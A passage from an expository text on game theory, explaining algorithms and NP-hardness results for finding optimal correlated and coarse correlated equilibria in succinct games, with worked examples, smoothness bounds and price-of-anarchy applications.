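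No-regret learning also finds approximate equilibria in these games, but the number of rounds grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, while the ellipsoid algorithm's running time grows only like a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

### A precision error and its repair

The original algorithm does not always find an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, describe a counterexample that Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found in 2010. It is a symmetric three-player game with two actions per player and rational payoffs. In symmetric games, the algorithm mixes only symmetric product distributions, in which all players use the same mixed strategy. The game's only CE that is such a mixture has irrational probabilities, but the algorithm outputs rational ones. Since each player has two actions, the example also applies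 to CCE.

The mistake in the original proof concerns the number of digits in the coefficients of the cuts. Each cut averages many of the inequalities (6), so its coefficients can have more digits than theirs. The size of the starting ball and the volume at which the method may safely stop both depend on the number of digits. With the original settings, the small system at the end may still have a solution, and the last step then fails. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had noticed the difficulty and proposed a rounding procedure, but they acknowledged in an addendum that it was not sufficient. Stein and colleagues later withdrew their paper, although Jiang and Leyton-Brown believe that its technical results are correct. The flaw affects only exact equilibria, since a slightly modified version of the method still finds an $\varepsilon$-CE in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

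Jiang and Leyton-Brown repair the algorithm by replacing each product distribution with a single action profile. The mediator's average payment under $x$ is zero, so the first player has at least one action that keeps the average at zero or above. The repaired algorithm fixes that action, then does the same for each remaining player in turn. The resulting profile has a net payment of at least zero, so its inequality in (6) fails.

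In the chicken example, fixing the row driver to "stop" raises the average payment from 0 to 2/3, and then fixing the column driver to "go" raises it to 3. The cut is now the inequality for the profile (stop, go). This inequality is part of the original system, so it has no more digits than that system and the standard settings are safe. The repaired algorithm avoids the counterexample because its cut is not symmetric between the drivers, even though the prices in this example are.

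The repaired algorithm returns an exact CE that uses at most $nm(m-1)+1$ profiles. Such short equilibria were already known to exist, but this was the first polynomial-time algorithm to find one in succinct games.

### Why a welfare objective breaks the method

When the program includes welfare again, the mediator has to solve the dual (5), whose inequalities also contain $w(a)$ and the bound $t$. For any prices, the price terms still cancel on average under the product distribution $x$, which leaves $w(x)\le t$, where $w(x)$ is the expected welfare. This inequality is a valid cut if $w(x)$ is above $t$. Otherwise the oracle has found no cut, even though some profile may violate its own inequality.

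For example, suppose all the prices in chicken are zero and $t=7$. If both drivers toss fair coins, the expected welfare is 5, which is within the bound, but the profile where both drivers stop has welfare 8 and exceeds it. An oracle for (5) has to find profiles that exceed the bound, which is NP-hard in many succinct games even at zero prices.

This explains why one algorithm fails, but another might avoid the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden rule this out for eight classes of games, unless P = NP:

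| Class of game | A player's payoff | Source of the hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical (even bipartite, with few neighbours each) | depends on the actions of its neighbours in a graph | satisfiability |
| Polymatrix | sum of separate two-player games | a result by Bernhard von Stengel |
| Hypergraphical | sum of separate games within groups | includes graphical games |
| Congestion | minus the total delay on the resources it uses | exact cover |
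| Local effect | as in congestion games, but use of one resource can delay others | includes congestion games |
| Facility location | minus its distance to a facility and an equal share of the facility's cost | exact cover |
| Network design | minus equal shares of the cost of each link on its path | exact cover |
| Scheduling | minus the total processing time on its machine | exact cover, by a separate argument |

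The same paper gives fast algorithms for the best CE in a few other classes, such as symmetric games.

### Dominant outcomes

Most of these proofs use profiles that give every player its highest possible payoff at once, which Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call dominant outcomes. Many games have no dominant outcome. In chicken, for example, each driver's highest payoff is 5, but they cannot both get it.

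Let $M_p$ be player $p$'s highest payoff at any profile, and let $M=\sum_p M_p$. If the game has a dominant outcome, nobody can gain by deviating from it, so it is an equilibrium with welfare $M$. If the game has no dominant outcome, at least one player $p$ gets less than $M_p$ at every profile, so every profile, and therefore every joint distribution, has welfare below $M$. The best equilibrium therefore has welfare $M$ exactly when a dominant outcome exists.

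So if we could compute the best equilibrium quickly, we could also decide quickly whether a dominant outcome exists. If one does, the best equilibrium puts probability only on dominant outcomes, so we could draw one profile from it and check whether every player gets their maximum, without computing the equilibrium's exact welfare.

The lemma requires the numbers $M_p$ to be easy to compute, which is true in the games below but not in every succinct game. For example, computing a player's maximum payoff is NP-hard if the player earns 1 when the other players' actions make some logical formula true and 0 otherwise.

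### From satisfiability to graphical games

Consider the formula

$$(G\text{ or }H\text{ or not }J)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not }G\text{ or }J\text{ or }K).$$

Each bracket is a clause with three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. It is NP-hard even when every clause has exactly three literals and no variable occurs in more than five clauses.

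Papadimitriou and Roughgarden turn such a formula into a game. In this example, the game has six players. Four represent the variables $G$, $H$, $J$ and $K$, and each of them chooses "true" or "false" and always earns 0. The other two represent the clauses, and each points to one of the three variables in its clause. A clause player earns 1 if the value chosen for that variable makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise. For instance, the first clause player earns 1 by pointing to $J$ if the player for $J$ has chosen "false".

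The highest payoff of each clause player is 1, so $M=2$. If $G$ and $J$ both choose "true", the first clause player can point to $G$ and the second to $J$, and both earn 1. This is a dominant outcome whatever $H$ and $K$ do. In general, a dominant outcome requires every clause player to point to a true literal, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The game has 144 action profiles but a short description, because a clause player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its three neighbours, and so fits in a table of 24 numbers. A formula with a thousand clauses needs only a thousand such tables, so the translation takes polynomial time. If we could find the best equilibrium of every such game in polynomial time, we could also decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

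The game is also a polymatrix game. A clause player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate games with each variable player, and only the game with the variable it points to can give a nonzero payoff. The result therefore also holds for polymatrix games.

### From exact cover to congestion games

Given a set of $3k$ elements and a list of $\ell$ triples of them, the exact cover problem is to decide whether some $k$ of the triples cover every element exactly once. For example, if the elements are 1 to 6 and the triples are $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{3,4,5\}$ and $\{4,5,6\}$, the first and third triples form an exact cover.

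The corresponding congestion game has one player for each triple, one resource for each element, and one spare resource. Each player uses either the three resources in its triple or the spare one. An element's resource has a delay of 1 if one player uses it, and 2 for each user if more do. The spare resource has a delay of 3 for each user if at most $\ell-k$ players use it, and 4 for each if more do.

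No player can have a total delay below 3. If every player has a delay of 3, at most $\ell-k$ of them use the spare resource, so at least $k$ use their own triples. Those triples must be disjoint, because sharing an element would raise the delay, and $k$ disjoint triples cover all $3k$ elements. A dominant outcome therefore exists exactly when there is an exact cover.

In the example, the first and third players use their triples and the second uses the spare resource, for a total delay of 9. If we replace the third triple with $\{2,5,6\}$, every pair of triples overlaps, and the lowest total delay is 11.

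### From CE to CCE

The argument from dominant outcomes also works for CCE. A dominant outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so it is both a CE and a CCE. If no dominant outcome exists, no joint distribution reaches welfare $M$, whatever incentive constraints it satisfies. On this basis, Liu and colleagues state that finding the highest welfare of any CCE is NP-hard in the same eight classes.

The proof needs a correction for scheduling games because dominant outcomes are easy to detect there, as Papadimitriou and Roughgarden point out. They instead use a reduction from exact cover in which triples become machines and elements become jobs. A job takes 1 unit of time on a machine whose triple contains its element and 2 units on any other. Another $\ell-k$ dummy jobs take 3 units on any machine. Each job's cost is the total processing time on its machine. If an exact cover exists, $k$ machines can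 each run three element jobs while each dummy job has a machine to itself, for a total cost of $9k+3(\ell-k)$.

As printed, this reduction has a gap, because other assignments can have the same total cost as an exact cover. For example, the triples $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,4,5\}$ and $\{1,2,6\}$ contain no exact cover, but jobs 1, 2 and 3 can run on the first machine, 4 and 5 on the second, and 6 with the dummy job on the third. The total is $9+4+8=21$, the same as an exact cover would give. Making the dummy jobs take 4 units fixes this. An exact cover then costs $9k+4(\ell-k)$, and every other assignment costs more. The assignment from an exact cover is also a Nash equilibrium, so the corrected reduction works for both CE and CCE.

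### Is the difficulty only in maximising welfare?

One could object that these proofs have little to do with equilibrium. In the satisfiability game, the best CCE has the same welfare as the best profile chosen without incentive constraints, because variable players are indifferent between their actions and clause players already prefer to point to true literals. The reduction therefore shows that maximising welfare is hard, and finding the best CCE is hard as a result.

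The best CCE can be hard to find even when maximising welfare is trivial, although the objection is right about the proof. Suppose each clause player in the satisfiability game has a helper, who earns 1 for abstaining and 0 for helping, whatever anyone else does. A clause player earns 3 if helped, wherever it points, and the same as before if not. Welfare is highest when all the helpers help, because each clause player and its helper then earn 3 together, compared with at most 2 when the helper abstains.

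No CCE can give this outcome positive probability. A helper who helps with any positive probability earns less than 1 on average, and could get 1 by committing to abstain. So all the helpers abstain in every CCE, and the clause players play the original game. With $k$ clauses, the best CCE has welfare $2k$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Finding the best CCE is therefore NP-hard, even though the welfare-maximising profiles are obvious.

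Incentive constraints can also make the problem easier. Suppose each variable player earns 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", and replace each clause player with a spectator who gets a large reward whenever that clause is true. Every variable player then chooses "false" in every CCE, so the best CCE is obvious. Maximising welfare without these constraints still requires satisfying the formula if possible, so it remains NP-hard.

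### What the theorem leaves open

These reductions show only that finding the exact optimum is hard. With a thousand clauses, the hard problem is to tell whether the maximum welfare is 1,000 or at most 999, and a mediator might accept that difference.

A fairly good equilibrium is easy to find in the satisfiability game. If the variables choose at random, a clause with three different variables is true with probability 7/8. We can then fix the variables one at a time, as Jiang and Leyton-Brown fix actions, without lowering the expected number of true clauses. The resulting assignment makes at least 7/8 of the clauses true. If every clause player then points to a true literal where it has one, no player can gain by deviating, so this is a pure Nash equilibrium with at least 7/8 of the best possible welfare. Showing that even a rough approximation is hard in other games takes different reductions.

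The theorem also depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved or refuted by early December 2026. On 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). He believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". One reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published the next day, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem but reports no progress on P versus NP.

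Fortnow also points out that resolving whether P equals NP might not settle which problems we can solve in practice. An algorithm could prove that P = NP but be too slow to use, and even if P ≠ NP, existing solvers may handle the cases people care about.

### When one player's options depend on the others

Even finding one equilibrium is hard in generalised games, where each player's permitted strategies depend on what the others do. For example, when advertisers bid in repeated auctions under a budget, the other bids affect how much each one spends, and so which strategies keep it within budget. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that finding one approximate CE or CCE is PPAD-complete.

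PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A fixed-point argument like Nash's proves that the solution exists but doesn't provide a fast way to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class. Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. This conjecture is separate from P ≠ NP, but a proof that P = NP would refute it, because a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

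In this model, each player has limits on certain expected costs, such as spending. An equilibrium must satisfy every player's limits, and a player may deviate only in ways that satisfy its own. The set of permitted deviations therefore depends on the joint distribution $x$, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer a fixed list of linear inequalities.

Bernasconi and colleagues explain the proof with a simplified two-player version. Let the second player's payoff be $B$ and the first player's be $-B$, and write $B(h,g)$ for the second player's expected payoff when the players independently use the mixed strategies $h$ and $g$. A constraint on the first player requires it to use each action as often as the second player does, so both have the same overall mixed strategy $h$. If the first player rejects the mediator's plan, the only strategy it may commit to is $h$. The second player may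 commit to any $g$. The two equilibrium conditions are therefore

$$-B(x)\ge -B(h,h)\qquad\text{and}\qquad B(x)\ge B(h,g)\ \text{ for every } g.$$

Adding them cancels $B(x)$, the only term that depends on correlation, and leaves $B(h,h)\ge B(h,g)$ for every $g$. This is a Nash condition on $h$ alone, and finding such an $h$ is PPAD-hard for a suitable $B$. The full proof starts from polymatrix games, gives each player a copy on an opposing team, and uses constraints to make the two behave alike.

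The problem remains PPAD-complete with only two players, and also with many players who each have a constant number of actions and constraints. Both results allow an error that shrinks as one over a polynomial in the size of the game. If the error stays constant, an algorithm from 2023 finds an equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which is longer than polynomial but much shorter than exponential. Bernasconi and colleagues show that no algorithm can do substantially better, assuming a stronger conjecture about how long PPAD problems take.

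## Why doing better than the worst equilibrium is already hard

Barman and Ligett proved that, given a succinct game, it is NP-hard to decide whether any CCE has higher welfare than the worst CCE. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a CCE that improves on the worst one when such a CCE exists, even though finding some CCE is easy in the games they construct.

### An extra action for every player

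The proof starts from a succinct game $G$ with $n$ players in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any action profile has welfare at least some threshold, written OPT. The satisfiability game from the last section will do, with the number of clauses as the threshold. Barman and Ligett turn $G$ into a new game $G'$ by giving each player $p$ an extra action $b_p$ and changing the payoffs. They also choose a number $\varepsilon$ that is smaller than OPT but at least OPT$/n$. (In this construction $\varepsilon$ is an amount of welfare, and not the tolerance of an $\varepsilon$-CCE.) The payoffs in $G'$ depend on how many players use their extra action:

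| Players using the extra action | Payoff of each user | Payoff of each other player | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | $w(a)/n$ | $w(a)$ |
| exactly one | OPT$/n$ | 0 | OPT$/n$ |
| $k\ge 2$ | $\varepsilon/n$ | 0 | $k\varepsilon/n$ |

When all players use their original actions, they share the welfare of $G$ equally. If just one player switches to their extra action, that player gets OPT$/n$ and the others get nothing. If all players use their extra actions, a profile we call $b$, the welfare is $\varepsilon$. No other profile containing an extra action has higher welfare, because $\varepsilon$ is at least OPT$/n$.

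The profile $b$ is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who deviates drops from $\varepsilon/n$ to 0. It is also the worst CCE. A player who always plays $b_p$ gets at least $\varepsilon/n$ whatever the others do, so every CCE gives each player at least $\varepsilon/n$ and has welfare at least $\varepsilon$, which is the welfare of $b$.

Now suppose that some profile of $G$ has welfare at least OPT, and let $a^*$ be the profile of $G$ with the highest welfare. In $G'$ it gives each player $w(a^*)/n$. Switching to another original action cannot help a player, because each player gets an equal share of the welfare and $a^*$ already maximises it. Switching to $b_p$ yields OPT$/n$, which is at most $w(a^*)/n$. So $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium of $G'$, and its welfare is at least OPT, which is more than $\varepsilon$.

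Suppose instead that every profile of $G$ has welfare below OPT. Then player $p$ earns more from $b_p$ than from any original action, whatever the others do. If the others all play original actions, $p$ earns OPT$/n$ from $b_p$ and less from an original action. If another player uses an extra action, $p$ earns $\varepsilon/n$ from $b_p$ and nothing from an original action. Any joint distribution in which $p$ sometimes plays an original action therefore gives $p$ less than committing to $b_p$ would, so $b$ is the only CCE.

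So $G'$ has a CCE better than its worst one exactly when $G$ has a profile with welfare at least OPT. $G'$ is also succinct, because its description consists of the description of $G$ and two numbers.

### A two-player example

With two players, OPT = 1.5 and $\varepsilon=0.8$, the game $G'$ looks like this, where $w$ is the welfare of the chosen profile in the original game:

| | original action | $b_2$ |
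|---|---|---|
| **original action** | $w/2,\ w/2$ | 0, 0.75 |
| **$b_1$** | 0.75, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the original game reaches a welfare of 1.6, its best profile gives each player 0.8. A player who switches to the extra action gets only 0.75, so both players stay, and $G'$ has an equilibrium with twice the welfare of the worst one. If the original game reaches only 1.4, its best profile gives each player 0.7, and a player who switches still gets 0.75. $G'$ is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players use their extra actions in every CCE and the welfare is 0.8.

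With two players, the mediator can find out which case applies by checking every original profile, but with a hundred players there are too many to check. The mediator can still recommend $b$, which is always an equilibrium, but has no fast way to tell whether the players could do better.

The hard part is finding the good profile. To check a given candidate, the mediator only has to compare each player's payoff there with what that player's other actions would earn, which takes at most $nm$ comparisons in $G'$. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to a designer who already knows a good outcome and only needs to check that it is stable.

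### How much welfare is at stake

The choice of $\varepsilon$ determines how much welfare a mediator loses by settling for the worst equilibrium. Suppose we set OPT $=k$ for a formula with $k$ clauses and use the smallest permitted value, $\varepsilon=k/n$. If the formula is satisfiable, the best CCE has welfare $k$ and the worst has $k/n$. An algorithm that always found a CCE with more than $1/n$ of the best possible welfare would therefore decide satisfiability. In the six-player game from the last section, the best and worst equilibria have welfare 2 and 1/3.

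The original satisfiability game has an easily found Nash equilibrium with at least 7/8 of the best welfare. The same profile exists in $G'$ and has the same welfare there, so getting close to the maximum welfare is as easy as before. But unless the profile satisfies every clause, it is no longer an equilibrium, because each player gets less than $k/n$ and could get $k/n$ by switching to its extra action. Barman and Ligett show more generally that the problem stays hard even where welfare is easy to approximate without incentive constraints.

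At the other extreme, $\varepsilon$ can be 99 per cent of OPT. If no profile can exceed the threshold, as in the satisfiability game, every CCE then has at least 99 per cent of the highest welfare of any profile. Deciding whether any CCE beats the worst one is still NP-hard, but a better CCE could add at most 1 per cent of that highest welfare.

### Other goals

The same proof works for CE. Both $a^*$ and $b$ are Nash equilibria and therefore CEs. Every CE is a CCE, so $b$ is still the only CE when $G$ falls short of the threshold.

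The same argument applies to a mediator who wants to help the worst-off player. Every player gets exactly $\varepsilon/n$ at $b$ and at least that much in any CCE, so $b$ is the worst equilibrium by this criterion too. If $a^*$ is an equilibrium, it gives every player more than $\varepsilon/n$. It is therefore also NP-hard to decide whether any CCE gives the worst-off player more than the worst CCE does.

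Finding any Pareto-optimal CCE is also hard. The profile $b$ is Pareto optimal among the CCEs of $G'$ only if no better CCE exists, so an algorithm that returned any Pareto-optimal CCE would again determine whether $G$ reaches the threshold.

### Potential games

The games $G'$ are also potential games, a class that people usually regard as easy. A potential game has a single function $\phi$ of the action profile, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. Congestion games are the standard example. Every potential game has a pure Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by leaving a profile where $\phi$ is highest.

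Barman and Ligett give a potential for $G'$. It equals $w(a)/n$ if nobody uses an extra action, and

$$\phi(a)=\frac{\text{OPT}}{n}+\frac{(k-1)\,\varepsilon}{n}$$

if $k\ge 1$ players do. The first player to use its extra action moves from $w(a)/n$ to OPT$/n$, and each later one moves from 0 to $\varepsilon/n$, which matches the change in $\phi$ every time.

In the two-player example, the potential is 0.8 at the good equilibrium, 0.75 when one player uses its extra action, and 1.15 when both do. So a mediator that maximised the potential would choose the worst equilibrium.

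Finding a pure equilibrium can be slow even when a potential exists. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors, such as video makers, in proportion to how much each adds to the platform's value. The paper uses a weaker kind of potential, which rises whenever a contributor gains by joining or leaving. Contributors who keep making such moves always reach a pure Nash equilibrium, but they may need exponentially many steps. Finding one by any method is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a standard class of searches for a local optimum.

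### Approximate equilibria

Tolerating a small incentive to deviate can raise welfare a lot in these games. In the two-player example with a best original welfare of 1.4, each player gains only 0.05 by leaving the best profile. Players who ignore gains of that size will accept that profile, which raises welfare from 0.8 to 1.4.

Barman and Ligett show that the problem stays hard even with a small tolerance, meaning that players may gain slightly by deviating. In an $n$-player game, they ask for a CCE in which no player can gain more than $1/(2n^3)$ and whose welfare is at least $1+1/n$ times that of the worst CCE. With ten players, this means a tolerance of 0.0005 and an improvement of 10 per cent. No-regret learning finds some CCE with this tolerance in a polynomial number of rounds, but deciding whether one with the extra welfare exists is NP-hard under randomised reductions. A fast algorithm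 for this decision would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

For this proof, $G$ has to be a game in which it is NP-hard even to find a profile with welfare within 1 of the best, and OPT is now that best welfare. (Nobody knows its value beforehand, so the reduction tries a range of guesses.) Suppose a distribution $x$ meets both requirements:

1. Profiles with extra actions have welfare at most $\varepsilon$, so the improvement of $\varepsilon/n$ has to come from original profiles. Their welfare is at most OPT, and $\varepsilon$ is at least OPT$/n$, so $x$ must give them a total probability of at least $1/n^2$.
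2. At an original profile $a$, the players' gains from switching to their extra actions add up to OPT $-\,w(a)$. At other profiles, nobody loses by switching.
3. The tolerance limits the sum of all $n$ players' expected gains to $n/(2n^3)=1/(2n^2)$. Given that $x$ picks an original profile, its welfare is therefore on average within 1/2 of OPT.

Drawing polynomially many (in $n$) profiles from $x$ then almost certainly produces an original profile within 1 of the best.

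A more general version covers larger improvements. For any $\delta$ between $1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$ and 1, it is hard to find a CCE with a tolerance of $\delta/(2n^2)$ and more than $1+\delta$ times the worst welfare. With ten players and $\delta=1$, this means more than doubling the worst welfare with a tolerance of 0.005. The tolerance shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$ in every version, so these results do not cover a fixed tolerance, such as 0.01, as the number of players grows. The same paper gives an algorithm that finds nearly optimal approximate equilibria in games where deviation-adjusted welfare is easy to maximise approximately.

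### How general is the result?

This theorem, like the one about the exact optimum, concerns the worst case. The hard games are rather artificial, because a single player who uses its extra action wipes out the payoff of everybody who does not. Each player's payoff depends on every other player's action, so $G'$ is generally neither a graphical game with small neighbourhoods nor a polymatrix game, even when $G$ is both. In a short summary, Barman and Ligett list these two classes as open problems. For these classes, the hardness of finding the exact optimum does not by itself rule out a fast algorithm that beats the worst equilibrium.

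The theorem also doesn't imply that the worst equilibrium is bad. The price of anarchy is the highest welfare of any action profile divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. It can be as large as $n$ in the hard games, but it is small in many others. Barman and Ligett see their result as a new reason to study the price of anarchy, since a fast algorithm generally can't guarantee more welfare than the worst equilibrium gives.

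### Smoothness

The usual way to bound the price of anarchy is Tim Roughgarden's smoothness argument. Let $a^*$ be a profile with the highest welfare. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, for numbers $\lambda>0$ and $\mu>-1$, if

$$\sum_p u_p(a^*_p,a_{-p})\;\ge\;\lambda\,w(a^*)-\mu\,w(a)\qquad\text{for every } a\in A. \tag{8}$$

The left side is the sum of the payoffs each player would get by switching alone from its action in $a$ to its action in $a^*$ while the others keep playing $a$. The condition requires this sum to be large whenever the welfare of $a$ is far below the maximum.

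Now take any CCE $x$. No player gains by committing to its part of $a^*$, so

$$w(x)\;\ge\;\sum_p\sum_{a\in A} u_p(a^*_p,a_{-p})\,x(a)\;\ge\;\lambda\,w(a^*)-\mu\,w(x),$$

and therefore

$$w(x)\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,w(a^*). \tag{9}$$

The proof uses only one property of $x$, which is that no player gains by committing to one particular fixed action. A bound proved this way for pure Nash equilibria therefore also holds for mixed Nash equilibria, CE and CCE. It also holds for the average play of no-regret learners, apart from an error that vanishes with their average regret. When players minimise costs, an equilibrium's cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the lowest possible cost, in the notation of Piliouras and colleagues.

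In chicken, for example, the best profile is for both drivers to stop, with welfare 8. The sum on the left of (8) is 8 if both stop, $4+1=5$ if one stops and the other goes, and 2 if both go. These profiles have welfare 8, 6 and 0, so the sum is always at least $2+w(a)/2$, which is (8) with $\lambda=1/4$ and $\mu=-1/2$. By (9), every CCE has at least half the maximum welfare, or 4. This bound is tight, because a mediator who gives probability 1/3 to each profile in which at least one driver goes achieves exactly 4, and neither driver gains by refusing. The best CCE has welfare 20/3, so choosing well improves welfare by at most a factor of 5/3.

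Smoothness is often used to bound the price of anarchy in auctions, where welfare usually includes the seller's revenue. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) gives a bound of $e/(e-1)$ when sellers run several first-price auctions at once, so equilibria achieve at least 63 per cent of the best welfare.

### Firms that share a hiring algorithm

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) applies the argument to hiring. Several firms each want to hire one candidate from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to every firm, but the firms don't know these values. Each firm chooses how to rank the candidates, for example with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that other firms also use. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. Earlier work on this model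 showed that every firm may prefer the more accurate shared algorithm even though they would hire better people overall if each used its own evaluator. Kleinberg and colleagues ask how large this loss can be.

They show that every CCE loses at most half of the best possible welfare. Suppose one firm switches to the source it would use in the best profile, while the others stay put. If the candidate it would have hired there is still available, the firm hires somebody at least as good on average. If not, another firm has hired that candidate, whose value already counts towards current welfare. Summed over all firms, the payoffs from these switches are at least the best welfare minus the current welfare. This is (8) with $\lambda=\mu=1$, so the price of anarchy is at most 2 for every CCE.

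The bound requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, however it ranks the others. If sources can be arbitrarily unreliable, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of firms. For milder violations it grows gradually; for example, if the right order is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9 times as likely as the wrong one, the bound is about 2.23.

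The factor of 2 is also nearly exact when there are many firms. Suppose only two candidates are worth anything, one worth 1 and the other slightly less. One source always ranks the best candidate first and the others at random. Another puts both good candidates near the top in random positions. If every firm uses the first source, they hire the best candidate and almost certainly miss the other, but no firm gains by switching. If every firm used the second, they would hire both.

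Such a bound limits how much a mediator can gain by selecting a CCE. In the hiring game, the best CCE has at most twice the welfare of whichever CCE the firms reach. In the platform game described earlier, the bound covers the platform's value rather than the contributors' total payoff. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if no contributor's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the platform's best affordable value is at most 2.5 times its expected value in any CCE. Their proof does not use smoothness.

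### Does high welfare make equilibria easier to find?

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard even in games where all equilibria have good welfare, as Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) show in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*. They add a third player to an arbitrary two-player game. This player has no influence on the outcome and receives a payoff that brings the total up to a constant. Every profile then has the same welfare, so the price of anarchy is 1, but finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as it was in the two-player game.

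The situation changes if smoothness itself proves that every equilibrium is fully efficient, with $\lambda/(1+\mu)=1$. By (8), the players' regrets over $T$ rounds then add up to at least

$$\lambda\,T\,w(a^*)-(1+\mu)\sum_{t=1}^{T}w(a^t)\;\ge\;0,$$

because no round has welfare above $w(a^*)$. Now let the players use optimistic gradient descent, a no-regret method in which each player shifts its mixed strategy towards actions that pay well and expects the next round to resemble the last. For this method, the sum of regrets is at most a constant minus a multiple of the squared gains that players could have made by deviating in each round. The sum can only stay above zero if those gains are small in most rounds. So at some point the players' strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the number of rounds needed grows like one over the square of the tolerance. Two-player zero-sum games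 fit this pattern once we add a constant to make the total positive. In games where $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ only approaches 1 as the number of players grows, and does so fast enough, nearly all players end up with little to gain.

For games further from full efficiency, Anagnostides and Sandholm use clairvoyant gradient descent, in which players run a short inner computation so that each responds to the others' new strategies rather than their old ones. This method quickly finds an approximate CCE. If all approximate Nash equilibria have welfare clearly above the smoothness bound (9), this CCE does too.

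This is consistent with Barman and Ligett because the smoothness bound can be lower than the welfare of the worst CCE. The best smoothness bound is the lowest welfare in a set of distributions larger than the set of CCEs. A distribution belongs to this larger set if the players' gains from committing to their parts of $a^*$ add up to no more than zero. Some players may therefore gain as long as others lose enough, and gains from committing to other actions are not restricted.

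The difference is large in Shapley's three-by-three game from the first section, without the small penalty. Smoothness guarantees nothing here, because there is a profile with zero welfare from which either player would still get zero by switching alone to their part of $a^*$. But whatever the opponent does, exactly one of a player's three actions earns 1, so the best fixed action earns at least 1/3 on average. Each player therefore gets at least 1/3 in any CCE, and welfare is at least 2/3.

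The same gap appears in $G'$. If two players use their extra actions while the rest play their parts of an original profile $a^*$, the welfare is only $2\varepsilon/n$. Neither of the two gains by switching alone to their action in $a^*$, so this profile belongs to the larger set. With more than two players, it is not a CCE, because the others would rather use their extra actions. An algorithm can therefore beat the smoothness bound in $G'$ by returning $b$, the worst CCE.

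Anagnostides and Sandholm leave open whether beating the worst distribution in the larger set is NP-hard in general. They also ask whether a fast algorithm can always find a CCE whose welfare is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. Their method does not guarantee this.

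## Exact algorithms for games with special structure

The dual program (5) has few unknowns but a constraint for every action profile. A computer can still solve it quickly if a subroutine quickly finds the profile with the highest deviation-adjusted welfare, because that profile's constraint is the one a candidate solution violates most. A mediator can therefore find the best equilibrium by repeatedly finding the best single profile of a game with modified payoffs. Finding that profile is hard for the games in the last two sections, but the structure of several other classes makes it easy.

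### From the best profile to the best equilibrium

We write the deviation-adjusted welfare in (5) as

$$\tilde w_y(a)=w(a)+\sum_{p,j}y_{pj}\big[u_p(a)-u_p(j,a_{-p})\big]. \tag{10}$$

Jiang and Leyton-Brown call this problem "coarse" to distinguish it from the version for CE. They prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm can maximise (10) for any prices, then the best CCE can also be found in polynomial time. The proof runs the ellipsoid method on the dual, with the maximisation algorithm as its oracle. As in the search for any CCE, each round tests the centre of an ellipsoid and uses a violated constraint as a cut. The centre here is a pair $(y,t)$. If a price in $y$ is negative, the cut is the constraint that this price be nonnegative. Otherwise, the oracle finds the profile $a$ with the highest $\tilde w_y(a)$, and the constraint for $a$ becomes the cut if $\tilde w_y(a)$ exceeds $t$.

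Unlike (6), the dual has solutions. If no profile exceeds $t$, the centre satisfies every constraint, so $t$ is an upper bound on the welfare of every CCE. The method records $t$ and cuts away points with an equal or higher value. After polynomially many rounds, the recorded bounds are close enough to the minimum to determine it exactly.

This gives the highest welfare of any CCE, but not the equilibrium itself. To find the equilibrium, the mediator lists the profiles that the oracle returned as cuts. If the dual had contained only the constraints for these profiles, the method would have made the same cuts and reached the same minimum. By duality, program (4) restricted to the listed profiles therefore has the same maximum as the full program. The restricted program is small enough to solve directly, and its solution is a best CCE. The mediator can draw from this CCE quickly because it is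 a short list of profiles with their probabilities.

The list is short because each player has few actions. In games with several moves, a player may have too many complete plans to list. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) constructs small game trees in which every optimal CE over such plans needs exponentially many profiles.

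Because the ellipsoid method is slow in practice, Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest replacing it with column generation, which starts by solving (4) over only a few profiles. The solution also gives dual values, and the oracle searches for a profile whose adjusted welfare at these values exceeds the current bound. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that profile and solves again. If not, the current equilibrium is optimal. For games without a fast oracle, they propose using an integer-programming solver for the maximisation. Barman and Ligett base their algorithm for approximate equilibria on an approximate oracle.

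The same approach works for a mediator who wants to maximise the worst-off player's payoff. The dual then also includes a weight for each player, and the oracle maximises (10) with the weighted sum of payoffs in place of $w(a)$.

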